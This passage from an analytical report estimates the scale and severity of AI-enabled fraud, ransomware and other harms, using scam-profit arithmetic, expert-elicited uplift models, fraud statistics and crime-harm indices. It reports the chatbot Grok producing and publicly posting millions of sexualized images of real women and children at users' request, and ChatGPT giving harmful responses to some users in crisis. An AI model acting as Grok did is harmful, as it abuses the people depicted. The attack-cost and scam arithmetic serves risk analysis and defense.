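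Prices per attempt can mislead if the attempts fail. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models whose weights anyone can download with models that only their developers can run. A long run on the easier network cost about $85 with two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese models. But GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Attackers care about the cost per success, which is c divided by p. If a $46 run worked one time in ten, each success would cost $460, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's median on a much harder network.

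The institute found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a downloadable model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards anyone can remove, would appear by about mid-2027. The institute cautioned that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the big jumps in ability that closed models made from April 2026 onward.

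### Turning a success into money

Sending a scam message or breaking into an account can be cheap, but it is only part of the crime. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argued that the hard part is usually getting paid. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud, so thieves recruit *money mules*, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by a method the bank cannot reverse. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank catches on. Herley concluded that the supply of mules limits this kind of theft much more than the supply of stolen passwords does, and that this is why passwords sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts they opened.

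A cost that arises only when the scam succeeds belongs with v. If m is the cost of collecting from one victim, the condition becomes:

profit = N(p(v − m) − c) − F

Suppose that a gang in harm A can move $10,000 through each mule's account before the bank closes it, and that each account costs $500. The gang needs 1,200 accounts to collect its $12 million, at a cost of $30 per victim. At a success rate of 0.5%, this reduces the profit on an automated approach from $2.90 to $2.75, which would not deter anyone. The shortage of accounts matters more than their price. A gang that can find only 300 accounts can collect $3 million, from 5,000 victims. One million approaches will produce that many victims, so the gang gains nothing from sending a second million, however cheap they are.

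If collecting the money is the bottleneck, cheaper persuasion will add much less harm than the falling price of messages suggests. But Herley's evidence dates from when the internet had two billion users, and scammers can now avoid using mules by persuading victims to pay in cryptocurrency, which cannot be reversed. The Arup clerk sent the money to the gang's accounts, so nobody had to steal a password. How much the bottleneck has eased is probably the most important unknown in estimating how far fraud can scale.

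### Sorting real prospects from false ones

Someone who replies to a scam may be about to pay, or may be suspicious, broke or bored. Scammers used to spend hours talking with each person who replied, and most of these conversations led to nothing. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley treated the wasted conversations as false positives. If a good prospect brings a net gain of G and each attempt on a bad one costs C, then pursuing everyone is profitable only if the share of good prospects is above C / (G + C). If one person in 100 is a good prospect, G has to be more than 99 times C.

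Below that share, the scammer has to choose whom to pursue, which is hard when good prospects are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would pay, and the scammer can afford at most 20 attempts for each success. The scammer then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among people who would pay as among everyone else, and few such signs exist. The scammer could learn these signs by studying many victims, but would need to know them already to find that many victims.

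Herley used this to explain the absurd stories in emails from supposed Nigerian princes. Most people delete them, which helps the scammer by screening out unlikely victims at no cost. The few who reply are unusually likely to pay.

Language models could make the sorting unnecessary. With a gain of $600 and $20 of labor per conversation, a scammer needs at least one good prospect in about 31 replies to break even. If software holds the conversation for $0.50, one in 1,200 is enough. The scammer then has more reason to replace the silly story with a believable one, so people who used to delete the email may start to reply. The AI-linked investment frauds in the FBI's figures involve thousands of simultaneous conversations, which fits this pattern, though the data do not show what the conversations cost.

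### How defenders change the sum

Mass attacks are easy to notice because, as Herley observed, a message sent to millions of people also alerts the companies that filter messages. Language models weaken this protection because they can word the message differently for every victim, but they also help defenders. In the 2024 phishing trial, Heiding and colleagues asked language models to judge the intention behind emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified well over 90% of the phishing emails with few false alarms.

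In the worked example, a filter that blocks 90% of messages reduces the success rate from 0.5% to 0.05% and the income per approach from $3 to $0.30. Each approach costs $0.10, so the gang still makes $0.20, although it now needs 145,000 approaches instead of 10,000 to recover its fixed cost. The filter has to block about 97% of messages before the scam loses money. If a bank stops half of all fraudulent payments, the profit per approach falls from $2.90 to $1.40. Stopping half the payments would be enough to end the business of a human caller who succeeds 1% of the time and makes a profit of $1 a call. Partial defenses that used to eliminate a scam will often only reduce its profit when approaches are cheap.

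Companies are better placed, because they can use several defenses against an attacker. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considered what happens when AI makes every attempt different. A worm that repeats the same trick a million times will usually fail every time if it fails once, but if the attempts differ, each has a separate chance of success. If each of n defenses fails with probability q, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets past them all is 1 − (1 − qⁿ)ᴺ. With ten weak defenses that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of success. To keep the chance that low against five million attempts, the defender needs only 17 more defenses of the same quality.

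That result assumes that the defenses fail independently and that attackers do not learn. If an attacker who breaks a defense once can get past it every time afterward, the defender has to notice the attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, a company has 15 defenses that each take about 20 tries to break, and it detects 5% of the tries. Together, 100,000 such attackers have less than a 5% chance of a single breach. If the company detects 10% of the tries, the chance falls to about one in 100 million. Nobody was monitoring the AI Security Institute's test network, so the $168 figure describes an attack on a company that detects nothing.

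Lohn's arithmetic is of little use to the victims of harm A. A firm worried about harm B can require a second signature and a call back to a known number before it sends $5 million, at a trivial cost compared with the payment. A household that receives a fake bank alert has a spam filter, the bank's fraud checks and its own judgment, but no practical way to add another 17 defenses.

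## Estimating how many people are harmed in a year

The cost of an attack shows whether it would be profitable, but not how many criminals will try it or how many people they will harm. For crimes, analysts usually multiply the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the success rate and the harm per success. For harms without an attacker, they multiply a system's number of users by the rate at which something goes wrong. Either estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so it helps to check it against crime reports and victim surveys, which have their own errors.

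### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, applied the four factors of expected annual harm to nine kinds of cyberattack. They sorted attackers by skill and resources, from hobbyists to the best government hackers. In the simplest scenario, an amateur sends phishing emails and alters a company's invoices. Small criminal groups steal data for extortion, or steal passwords and sell them. Gangs of about ten people overwhelm websites with traffic or use ransomware against small or large companies. State-backed hackers sabotage small or large infrastructure, such as power utilities, and the most capable states carry out espionage.

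None of the nine scenarios is a mass scam against ordinary people, as harm A is. Even the phishing scenario, which targets small businesses and regional banks, is closer to harm B, the executive impersonations.

The estimate for each scenario starts with a baseline, the annual damage if criminals got no real help from AI. The most fully documented of these scenarios is ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands money.

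Nobody knows how many gangs do this, so the researchers estimated the number. They assumed that about 700 criminal affiliates rent ransomware from its makers, and that 200 of these are gangs of about ten people. They estimated that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs.

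They had three estimates of how many attacks each gang attempts in a year. The gang's working hours would allow about 150, the number of known successful attacks suggested 350, and a steady income would require 400. They chose 200, giving the most weight to working hours.

An attack has to succeed at nine steps, including getting in, gaining administrator rights and spreading to other computers. The researchers gave each step a 50% to 90% chance of success. Multiplied together, these come to a 6.4% chance of succeeding at all nine.

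| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Separate range for each of nine steps |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The average ransom is low because the researchers assumed that only 30% of victims pay, at a mean of $550,000. With the two costs rounded to a total of $0.8 million, the baseline is:

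10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

This comes to 128 successful attacks a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues multiplied the implied income per criminal by the number of people they thought worked as ransomware affiliates. The total was about $600 million in ransoms, compared with the $813 million that the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This makes the baseline plausible, but several other combinations of gangs and attempts would have given the same total.

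Setting every factor in the table to the low end of its range gives about $29,000 a year, and setting every factor to the high end gives more than $16 billion. Both totals are very unlikely, because 13 separate estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. To get a more realistic range, the researchers used *Monte Carlo sampling*, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. In each round, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The researchers repeated this 100,000 times to see how often each total occurred.

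### How AI changes the estimate

To estimate uplift, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve tasks of a certain difficulty. The tasks came from the benchmarks Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Their companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that they relied on expert judgment because the links between AI capabilities and damage are too complex to calculate directly. The nuclear industry also uses expert judgment for some risks.

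Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario alone, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five fictional experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked those answers for implausible values.

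The researchers calculated two of their three kinds of uplift as ratios:

- **Efficacy uplift** = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without AI
- **Volume uplift** = (actors × attempts per actor with AI) ÷ (actors × attempts per actor without AI)

Suppose that AI raises the chance of success in the ransomware example from 6.4% to 8%, the number of gangs from 10 to 12 and the attempts per gang from 200 to 220. The efficacy uplift is 1.25 and the volume uplift is 1.32. If the loss per attack stays the same, the annual damage is 1.65 times as large, or about $169 million.

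Target uplift has no simple formula, so the researchers compared scenarios that differed mainly in victim size. They found no clear target uplift in ransomware. AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but barely changed the number attacking large ones. In attacks on infrastructure, AI drew relatively more attackers toward large targets, but successful attacks grew less on those targets than on small ones.

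The estimated damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing by amateurs had the largest uplift. The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so this doesn't mean that AI helps with seven-ninths of all cyberattacks. The phishing result is also weaker than it looks, because it comes entirely from simulated experts and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

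In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage, the estimated damage was lower with AI. The simulated experts thought unreliable tools could slow down skilled attackers, so they lowered several factors a little, and these small reductions multiplied into a large one. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and reduced the average further.

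No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts mentioned the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure as limits on attempts. These would limit a ransomware gang, which must work through each victim's network, more than a gang that sends toll messages. In these estimates, AI increases the number of attacks more by bringing in new attackers than by having existing ones attack more often.

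In the one scenario both groups scored, the human experts expected AI to increase damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, with average differences within 6%. They disagreed about quantities such as the number of gangs, where the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. If four factors are each 40% lower, their product is 87% lower, so moderate disagreements can become very large.

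The human answers had problems too. One expert seemed to have ignored the baseline for a factor, giving a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer no matter how capable the AI was.

With the AI of October 2025, the most common total in the simulated results was about $103 million a year. One result in twenty was below $9 million, and one in twenty was above $1.7 billion. The closeness of $103 million to the $102 million baseline doesn't mean that AI added nothing, because the first figure is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is several best guesses multiplied together.

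Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but suggest that the results could help people compare scenarios and set priorities. They assumed that attackers could use AI without any safeguards and that defenders would not respond. Both assumptions probably raise the estimates.

Murray and colleagues assumed AI capabilities that are now out of date. The best results they used were 55% of tasks solved on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK's hardest test network in late 2026 are far more capable. The team also estimated the damage if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks, which is probably a better guide to the present. In that case, the most common total for ransomware against small companies was $196 million, again based on estimates from simulated experts.

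An uplift ratio is undefined for a kind of attack that never happened without AI. If amateurs never attacked uranium plants before AI, for example, calculating the volume uplift from the first such attack would mean dividing by zero. Harm D, the mass-casualty attack, may have this problem. In such cases, an analyst has to estimate the new yearly chance directly instead of multiplying the old chance by an uplift ratio.

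### Users multiplied by a rate

Some AI harms involve no criminal. A chatbot may respond badly to someone in a mental health crisis, for example. The number of people harmed then depends on how many use the chatbot and how often it fails them:

people harmed = users × share in a risky situation × share who get a bad response × share whom the response makes worse off

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the second quantity for ChatGPT. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

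ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) multiplied this by 0.15% to get 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did the same with 0.07% and got 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. With this many users, even a rare event affects many people, and a change of 0.05 percentage points in either rate would add or remove 400,000.

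The 1.2 million are people in difficulty, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have found help through it. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. Such an improvement can prevent a great deal of harm without changing that number of people.

The rate of bad responses can't be taken directly from a safety test either. In OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm, its new model gave acceptable answers 91% of the time. Multiplying the other 9% by 1.2 million would give 108,000 people a week with a bad response. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were difficult, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Nobody has published a good estimate of the share of people whom a bad response makes worse off, which is the last quantity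 in the formula.

Rare conditions are also hard to detect accurately, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose 0.05% of 800 million users, or 400,000 people, are in crisis. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag about 1.16 million people, more than two-thirds of them false alarms. An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this, but a small mistake in the false-alarm rate would still change the estimate a lot.

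A weekly rate also doesn't convert easily into an annual one. If the same 1.2 million people had these conversations every week, the annual total would be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The actual total is somewhere in between, and finding it requires tracking users over time. The three groups overlap as well, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

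### What gets reported

Estimates of fraud can be checked against reports from victims. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. In 2024 it received 859,532, with losses of $16.6 billion. The 2025 report was the first with a section on AI, which covers 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses (SecureWorld, 2026). Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI losses, and the other 18,000 or so AI complaints average about $14,500 each.

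The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. SecureWorld calls the $893 million a floor, and it probably is, because many victims never learn that a message or voice was synthetic and many others never complain. But the true figure could be lower, because some people may blame AI for a convincing message that a person wrote.

The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, which suggests that the federation applied one multiplier to everything. If so, the $6.3 billion adds no information about how often victims report AI fraud in particular.

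A single multiplier can also overstate total losses when people report large losses more often than small ones. If 1,000 people lose $100 each and 5% report it, while ten people lose $100,000 each and half report it, the authorities receive 55 reports of losses totaling $505,000. There are about 18 times as many victims as reports, but multiplying the reported losses by 18 gives more than $9 million, when the true total is $1.1 million.

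Surveys avoid some of this by asking a sample of people whether they were victims, so they can count those who told nobody. For England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimated from interviews that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. Victims made 348,944 reports directly to Report Fraud, the national reporting service, or about one for every 13 frauds. Some other victims told their bank, which may have passed the case on.

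The number of reports can rise without any change in crime. The banking body UK Finance sent Report Fraud about a million reports in the year to June 2026, 79% more than the year before. The ONS attributes most of the increase to closer contact with UK Finance's members. The survey shows a much smaller rise in fraud.

Other British figures also show modest or mixed changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that Cifas, a nonprofit that keeps a fraud database for its member organizations, recorded over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half-year. Identity fraud rose by 9%, but filings about false identities fell by 35%. The ONS survey found 689,000 cases of unauthorized access to personal information, a rise of 29%, but computer misuse overall was still 54% below its level in the year to March 2017. A separate government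 survey found that 19% of businesses had experienced cybercrime in the past year, about the same as the year before.

None of these figures separates crimes that used AI from those that did not, so they cannot measure uplift, but they do limit how large it could be. If AI had tripled the number of frauds against British households by mid-2026, the ONS survey would have shown far more than an 11% rise, unless other kinds of fraud had fallen sharply. The survey lags, however, because people interviewed in June 2026 describe crimes from up to a year earlier. It also leaves out businesses and people in care homes and student halls, so it would miss harm B completely.

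The number of victims also depends on what counts as harm. The ONS estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025. About 3 million involved a loss, and the victims were fully refunded in 2.1 million of those cases. The count could therefore be 4.2 million, 3 million or 900,000, depending on whether it includes attempted frauds and refunded losses.

### How one answer can add billions

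A survey can estimate the number of victims fairly well and still estimate their total losses very badly. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, by Florêncio and Herley, shows how much a single answer can change the total. If 1,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, each stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

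In a 2006 FTC survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the researchers excluded two respondents' answers, one of which claimed a loss of $999,999 from stolen intellectual property. Including both would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, tripling them. The FTC's published estimates of identity theft losses were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, which looks more like noise than a sudden fall and recovery.

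Errors in surveys of losses do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no upper limit on an exaggeration or a typing mistake. The problem is worse for rare crimes. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% invent a loss, half of the reported losses are fictional. If victims are five times as likely as others to agree to an interview, the survey will overestimate the number of victims about fivefold.

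Counting victims is safer than adding up their losses because a false answer can add only one victim. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people finds 50 real victims who lost $600 each, a total of $30,000. One respondent who invents a $50,000 loss would raise the number of victims by 2% but the total losses by 167%.

Florêncio and Herley recommend dividing the average loss by the median loss, the loss of the person in the middle. A high ratio means a few people lost most of the money, so the average depends on whether the survey happened to include them. The ratio for wealth in the United States is about 4, and statisticians already need special samples of rich households to measure it. At higher ratios, an ordinary survey would have to be impractically large. They conclude that an estimate published without its median deserves no weight.

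For the impostor scams reported to the FTC in 2025, the ratio is about 25. It comes from reports, not a survey, so it may be accurate for the people who reported. But any estimate that extends the reported losses to people who did not report will depend heavily on a few very large losses.

The ransomware estimate has the same weakness. Its $550,000 average ransom comes from surveys by Sophos, a security company. Murray and colleagues multiplied the typical ransom Sophos reported for 2025, about $106,000, by about 5, the ratio of the average to the median ransom demand in an earlier survey. They acknowledged that Sophos had asked some victims about their most serious attack, which would push the figures up. The recovery cost, the largest part of the $815,000, also comes mainly from Sophos surveys.

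### Checking the illustrative harms

These records can be used to check the four illustrative harms. If victims of harm A reported at the British rate of about one in 13, their 2 million losses would produce about 155,000 reports a year. The FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025. Harm A could describe the United States that year only if victims reported much less often than the British did, or if six out of seven of those who complained did not mention AI, perhaps because they did not know it was involved.

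Harm B has 200 incidents a year, not far above the 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise that the FBI received. But the average loss in those complaints was about $224,000, compared with $5 million in harm B. Large companies may prefer not to report such thefts, so the FBI's average could be too low, but probably not by a factor of 22.

No AI-assisted attack has killed 100,000 people (harm D), but that is weak evidence about the yearly chance of one. If the chance were one in ten, there would still be a 35% probability of going ten years without such an attack, and if it were one in 10,000, ten years without one would be almost certain. An analyst has to build the estimate from its parts, as Murray and colleagues did for ransomware, but there are no past cases of harm D to show whether the estimate is off by a factor of ten or a thousand.

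## Putting different harms on one severity scale

Ranking two million scams against ten deaths requires deciding how many scams are as bad as one death. The dollar comparison of the four illustrative harms used a value of $10 million a life. Police forces also need to weigh ordinary crimes against each other, and researchers and officials in England and Wales have published three scales for doing so.

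### Weighting crimes by their sentences

A national crime total counts every offense once, however serious it is. The ONS estimate of 9.6 million headline crimes in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, for example, adds frauds and stolen phones to violent assaults. Frequent minor offenses therefore largely determine whether such a total rises or falls. Police recorded 308,325 shop thefts and 551 murders in 2012–13, so shoplifting had 560 times as much influence on the total as murder, as Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud pointed out in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index* (2016). A 0.2% fall in shoplifting would have offset a doubling of murders.

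Their index replaces the simple count with a weighted sum:

1. Find the offense's starting point in the official sentencing guidelines. This is the sentence for an adult with no previous convictions, before the judge considers anything that makes the case better or worse. If there are several starting points, use the lowest.
2. Convert it to days. Murder starts at 15 years, or 5,475 days. For a community sentence, use the time it takes to do the unpaid work. For a fine, use the time it takes to earn the money at the minimum wage.
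3. Multiply by the number of offenses that victims or witnesses reported that year.
4. Add up the results for all offenses.

The third step leaves out crimes that police or store detectives discover themselves, such as drug possession. Otherwise, a city would seem more dangerous when its police made more drug arrests.

The example below uses an invented town. The scores for murder and for a theft that usually brings a fine (2 points) match the February 2026 version of the index, which the Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing describes in *What is the Cambridge Crime Harm Index?* The burglary and robbery scores date from 2017.

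| Offense | Number | Days each | Total days | Share of offenses | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle theft | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 90% | 15% |
| Domestic burglary | 100 | 19 | 1,900 | 9% | 15% |
| Robbery | 10 | 365 | 3,650 | 1% | 28% |
| Murder | 1 | 5,475 | 5,475 | 0.1% | 42% |
| Total | 1,111 | | 13,025 | | |

If the town has 300 fewer bicycle thefts and ten more robberies the next year, its crime count falls by 26% and its harm score rises by 23%. The gap is smaller in the real figures. Between 2002–03 and 2011–12, the number of recorded crimes fell by 37% and the index by about 20%.

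Sherman and colleagues wanted a scale that elected governments had approved, that gave the same result everywhere, and that cost almost nothing. Sentencing guidelines meet all three tests, but some of the scores based on them are still conventions. Eleanor Neyroud, who maintains the index, considered updating the scores for fines to match current wages, which would have raised the largest from 3 days to 5.4. She kept the old scores because 5.4 days was too close to the score for a community sentence, which is a more serious penalty.

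### Three scales, three rankings

The ONS's own measure, the *Crime Severity Score*, was last updated in December 2025. It uses the average sentence that courts passed instead of the starting point. In the 2017 scores, for example, breaking into a home counts for 19 days on the Cambridge index and 438 on the ONS score.

*Comparing methods for measuring crime harm/severity* (Ashby, 2017) gives several reasons why the average sentence for a crime can misstate its severity. Persistent offenders get longer sentences, and some crimes attract more of them. Police deal with many minor shop thefts through on-the-spot fines, so the cases that reach court are unusually serious. Sherman and colleagues rejected actual sentences because they partly reflect the offender's record, and used the starting points in sentencing guidelines instead. Ashby countered that actual sentences can also reflect features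 of the crime itself. For example, burglars who talk their way into homes almost always choose vulnerable victims, which a starting point ignores. Many phone scammers may do the same.

When Ashby applied both scales to the same police records, domestic burglary accounted for 2.1% of all harm on the Cambridge index and 16.1% on the ONS score. The West Midlands ranked third among police areas for crime harm per resident on one scale and 17th on the other. Ashby found no reason to prefer either scale, and a police force would get very different answers depending on which it used to set its budget.

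The third scale is money. *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020* (Haslam, Acres and colleagues, 2026) adds up the cost of preventing a crime, the harm to the victim, and the cost of the police and court response. The Home Office's companion page, *Economic and social cost of crime* (2026), updates some of the figures. A homicide costs £3.83 million, a domestic burglary £7,710 and a fraud against an individual £2,880.

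The next table applies all three scales to the same 2019–20 estimates of about 3.7 million frauds and 164,000 rapes. For simplicity, it scores every rape as the rape of a woman aged 16 or over.

| Scale | One fraud | One rape | All frauds | All rapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge index (days) | 10 | 1,825 | 37 million | 299 million |
| ONS score (days) | 86 to 224 | 2,895 | 316 to 823 million | 475 million |
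| Home Office, original costs | £2,000 | £48,000 | £7.3 billion | £7.9 billion |
| Home Office, updated costs | £2,880 | £42,200 | £10.6 billion | £6.9 billion |

Rape does eight times as much harm as fraud on the Cambridge index. On the ONS score, the order depends on whether the frauds are mostly card and online banking fraud (86 days) or other kinds (224 days). The two are close on the Home Office scale, where rape ranks higher with the original costs and fraud ranks higher with the updated ones. The updated fraud figure is in 2023–24 prices, which are roughly a fifth higher than the 2019–20 prices in the rest of the table, but fraud would still rank higher after correcting for inflation.

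A less serious crime can therefore rank above a graver one even after weighting. In the Home Office figures, theft from businesses has the lowest cost per offense of the six business crimes, at £570, but the second-highest total cost, because there are 9.6 million thefts. Whether it is right to add up small harms at all is a moral question that a severity scale cannot settle.

### What a small fraud scores

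On the Cambridge index, fraud by false representation, which covers most scams, scored 10 days in 2017 regardless of the amount, so a $600 scam and the $25.6 million theft from Arup would score the same. Harm A, the automated scams, would score 20 million days a year and harm B, the executive impersonations, 2,000, although their dollar losses are nearly equal. The ten expected deaths a year in harm D, the mass-casualty attack, would score 54,750 days. Harm C, the fault in a widely used model, would score zero because a software fault is not a crime.

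The Home Office's £2,880 includes about £1,010 in stolen money, £610 in emotional harm, £360 in lost work and £280 in health care. Most of the rest is what banks spend on preventing and handling fraud. If a victim lost $600, or roughly £450, and the other costs stayed the same, the total would be about £2,320, only a fifth of it stolen money. That would raise harm A from $1.2 billion to about $6 billion. But the other costs may well be lower when the loss is small, and Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, did not have the data to separate types of fraud.

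They calculated the emotional harm with a formula:

cost per victim = chance of the effect × share of quality of life lost × duration in years × £70,000

The government values one year in full health at £70,000. At that rate, £610 is equivalent to about three days, so by this estimate the average fraud harms its victim about as much as losing three days of healthy life.

Victims report worse distress than the £610 implies. In a Police Foundation survey of fraud victims in two police areas, 58% felt worried, 56% experienced stress, 46% felt vulnerable and unsafe, and 18% experienced depression. If depression reduces quality of life by 15% for six months, it alone would cost 0.18 × 0.15 × 0.5 × £70,000, or £945 for the average victim. The 15% and six months are guesses, and the surveyed victims may have been worse affected than most. Still, Cornwell and Watkins counted only fear, depression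 and anxiety, and say that their figure is probably too low. The money scale includes distress, and better evidence could correct the estimate, but on the Cambridge index distress affects the score only if the Sentencing Council, which writes the guidelines, raises the starting point.

### Sexual images of real people

An analyst rating the severity of a fraud can start from the sum of money involved, but there is no such figure for sexual images that people make of others with AI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress real women and children in photos or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

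The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 9, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share suggests Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in that period, including images of men and children.

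Three million is the better estimate of sexualized images because it covers everyone pictured, and with a sample this large, chance would shift it by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate of about 23,000 images of children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. A larger problem is that the CCDH did not look at the original photos or the users' requests, or determine whether anyone had consented, as Particle News notes in *Report says Grok flooded X with 3 million sexualized images*. The number of images that abused a real person is therefore unknown.

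UK law also lagged behind the surge. Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, became a crime on February 6, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). That was about a month after the surge. Sharing such images was already a crime under the Online Safety Act 2023, but judges still had no sentencing guidelines for the act's offenses. The February 2026 version of the Cambridge index works around the missing guidelines by borrowing scores from "near" offenses, which are similar ones that have guidelines.

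The ranking can depend on which similar offense is used as a stand-in. Suppose a fifth of the 3 million images, or 600,000, sexualized a real adult without consent. The table shows their scores under three possible stand-ins, using 2017 scores for the Cambridge index, and compares them with harm A.

| Scale and stand-in offense | Score per image | 600,000 images | Harm A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, exposure and voyeurism | 10 days | 6 million days | 20 million days |
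| Cambridge, obscene publications | 91 days | 55 million days | 20 million days |
| Home Office, sexual offenses other than rape | £6,030 | £3.6 billion | £5.8 billion |

Harm A does more damage in the first and third rows, and the images do more in the second. None of the stand-ins fits well. The obscene publications category includes images of child abuse, and the Home Office category includes physical assaults. The comparison also sets images made in 11 days against a year of scams.

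Counting people instead of images could change the result again. If each person appeared in ten images, there would be 60,000 victims, and harm A would be larger on every row. The index also relies on reports from victims, and many people will never learn that someone made a sexual image of them. Leaving out unreported crimes makes sense for measuring drug arrests, but here it would leave out much of the harm.

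### Money, sentences or healthy years

Money is the only one of the three units that can be compared directly with the cost of prevention. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge that pricing a crime "may seem reductive" to its victims, and they leave out the fear it causes victims' families. The method can also undervalue harm to some victims. The lost-work part of the fraud estimate depends on wages and the share of victims who have jobs, so applying it to retired people alone would show almost no lost work. A $600 loss also counts the same whether a company or a pensioner loses the money.

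Scores based on sentences reflect a public judgment about how serious a crime is, and they need no new research. They fail when the harm is out of proportion to the offender's blame. In the 2017 scores, causing a death by careless driving counted for 3 days, the theft of a car for 5, and murder for 5,475, although careless driving and murder both killed someone. An accident in which a faulty AI model killed people would probably score low or not at all for the same reason. Sentences are also of little use for scoring harms that are new or legal.

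Healthy life years, also called quality-adjusted life years, measure effects on people whatever the cause, so they work for accidents and for harms with no financial loss. If half the people depicted in sexual images suffered a 10% drop in quality of life for six months, the average victim would lose about nine days of healthy life, three times the estimate for a fraud. Those inputs are again guesses, but a survey of victims could replace them. Healthy life years are a poor measure of financial losses. For the theft from Arup, they would count only the distress of its staff, and harm C would count for almost nothing if the affected firms lost only money.

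Since each unit leaves out something different, an analyst ranking harms should record deaths, distress and financial losses separately, then convert them using at least two severity scales. If harm A ranks above harm D on all of them, the choice of scale matters little. If the order changes from one scale to another, the ranking depends on a value judgment, and whoever makes the decision should know that.

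### Low, medium and high

Many organizations avoid these conversions by using a *risk matrix*, a grid that combines a label for how likely a harm is with a label for how bad it would be. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

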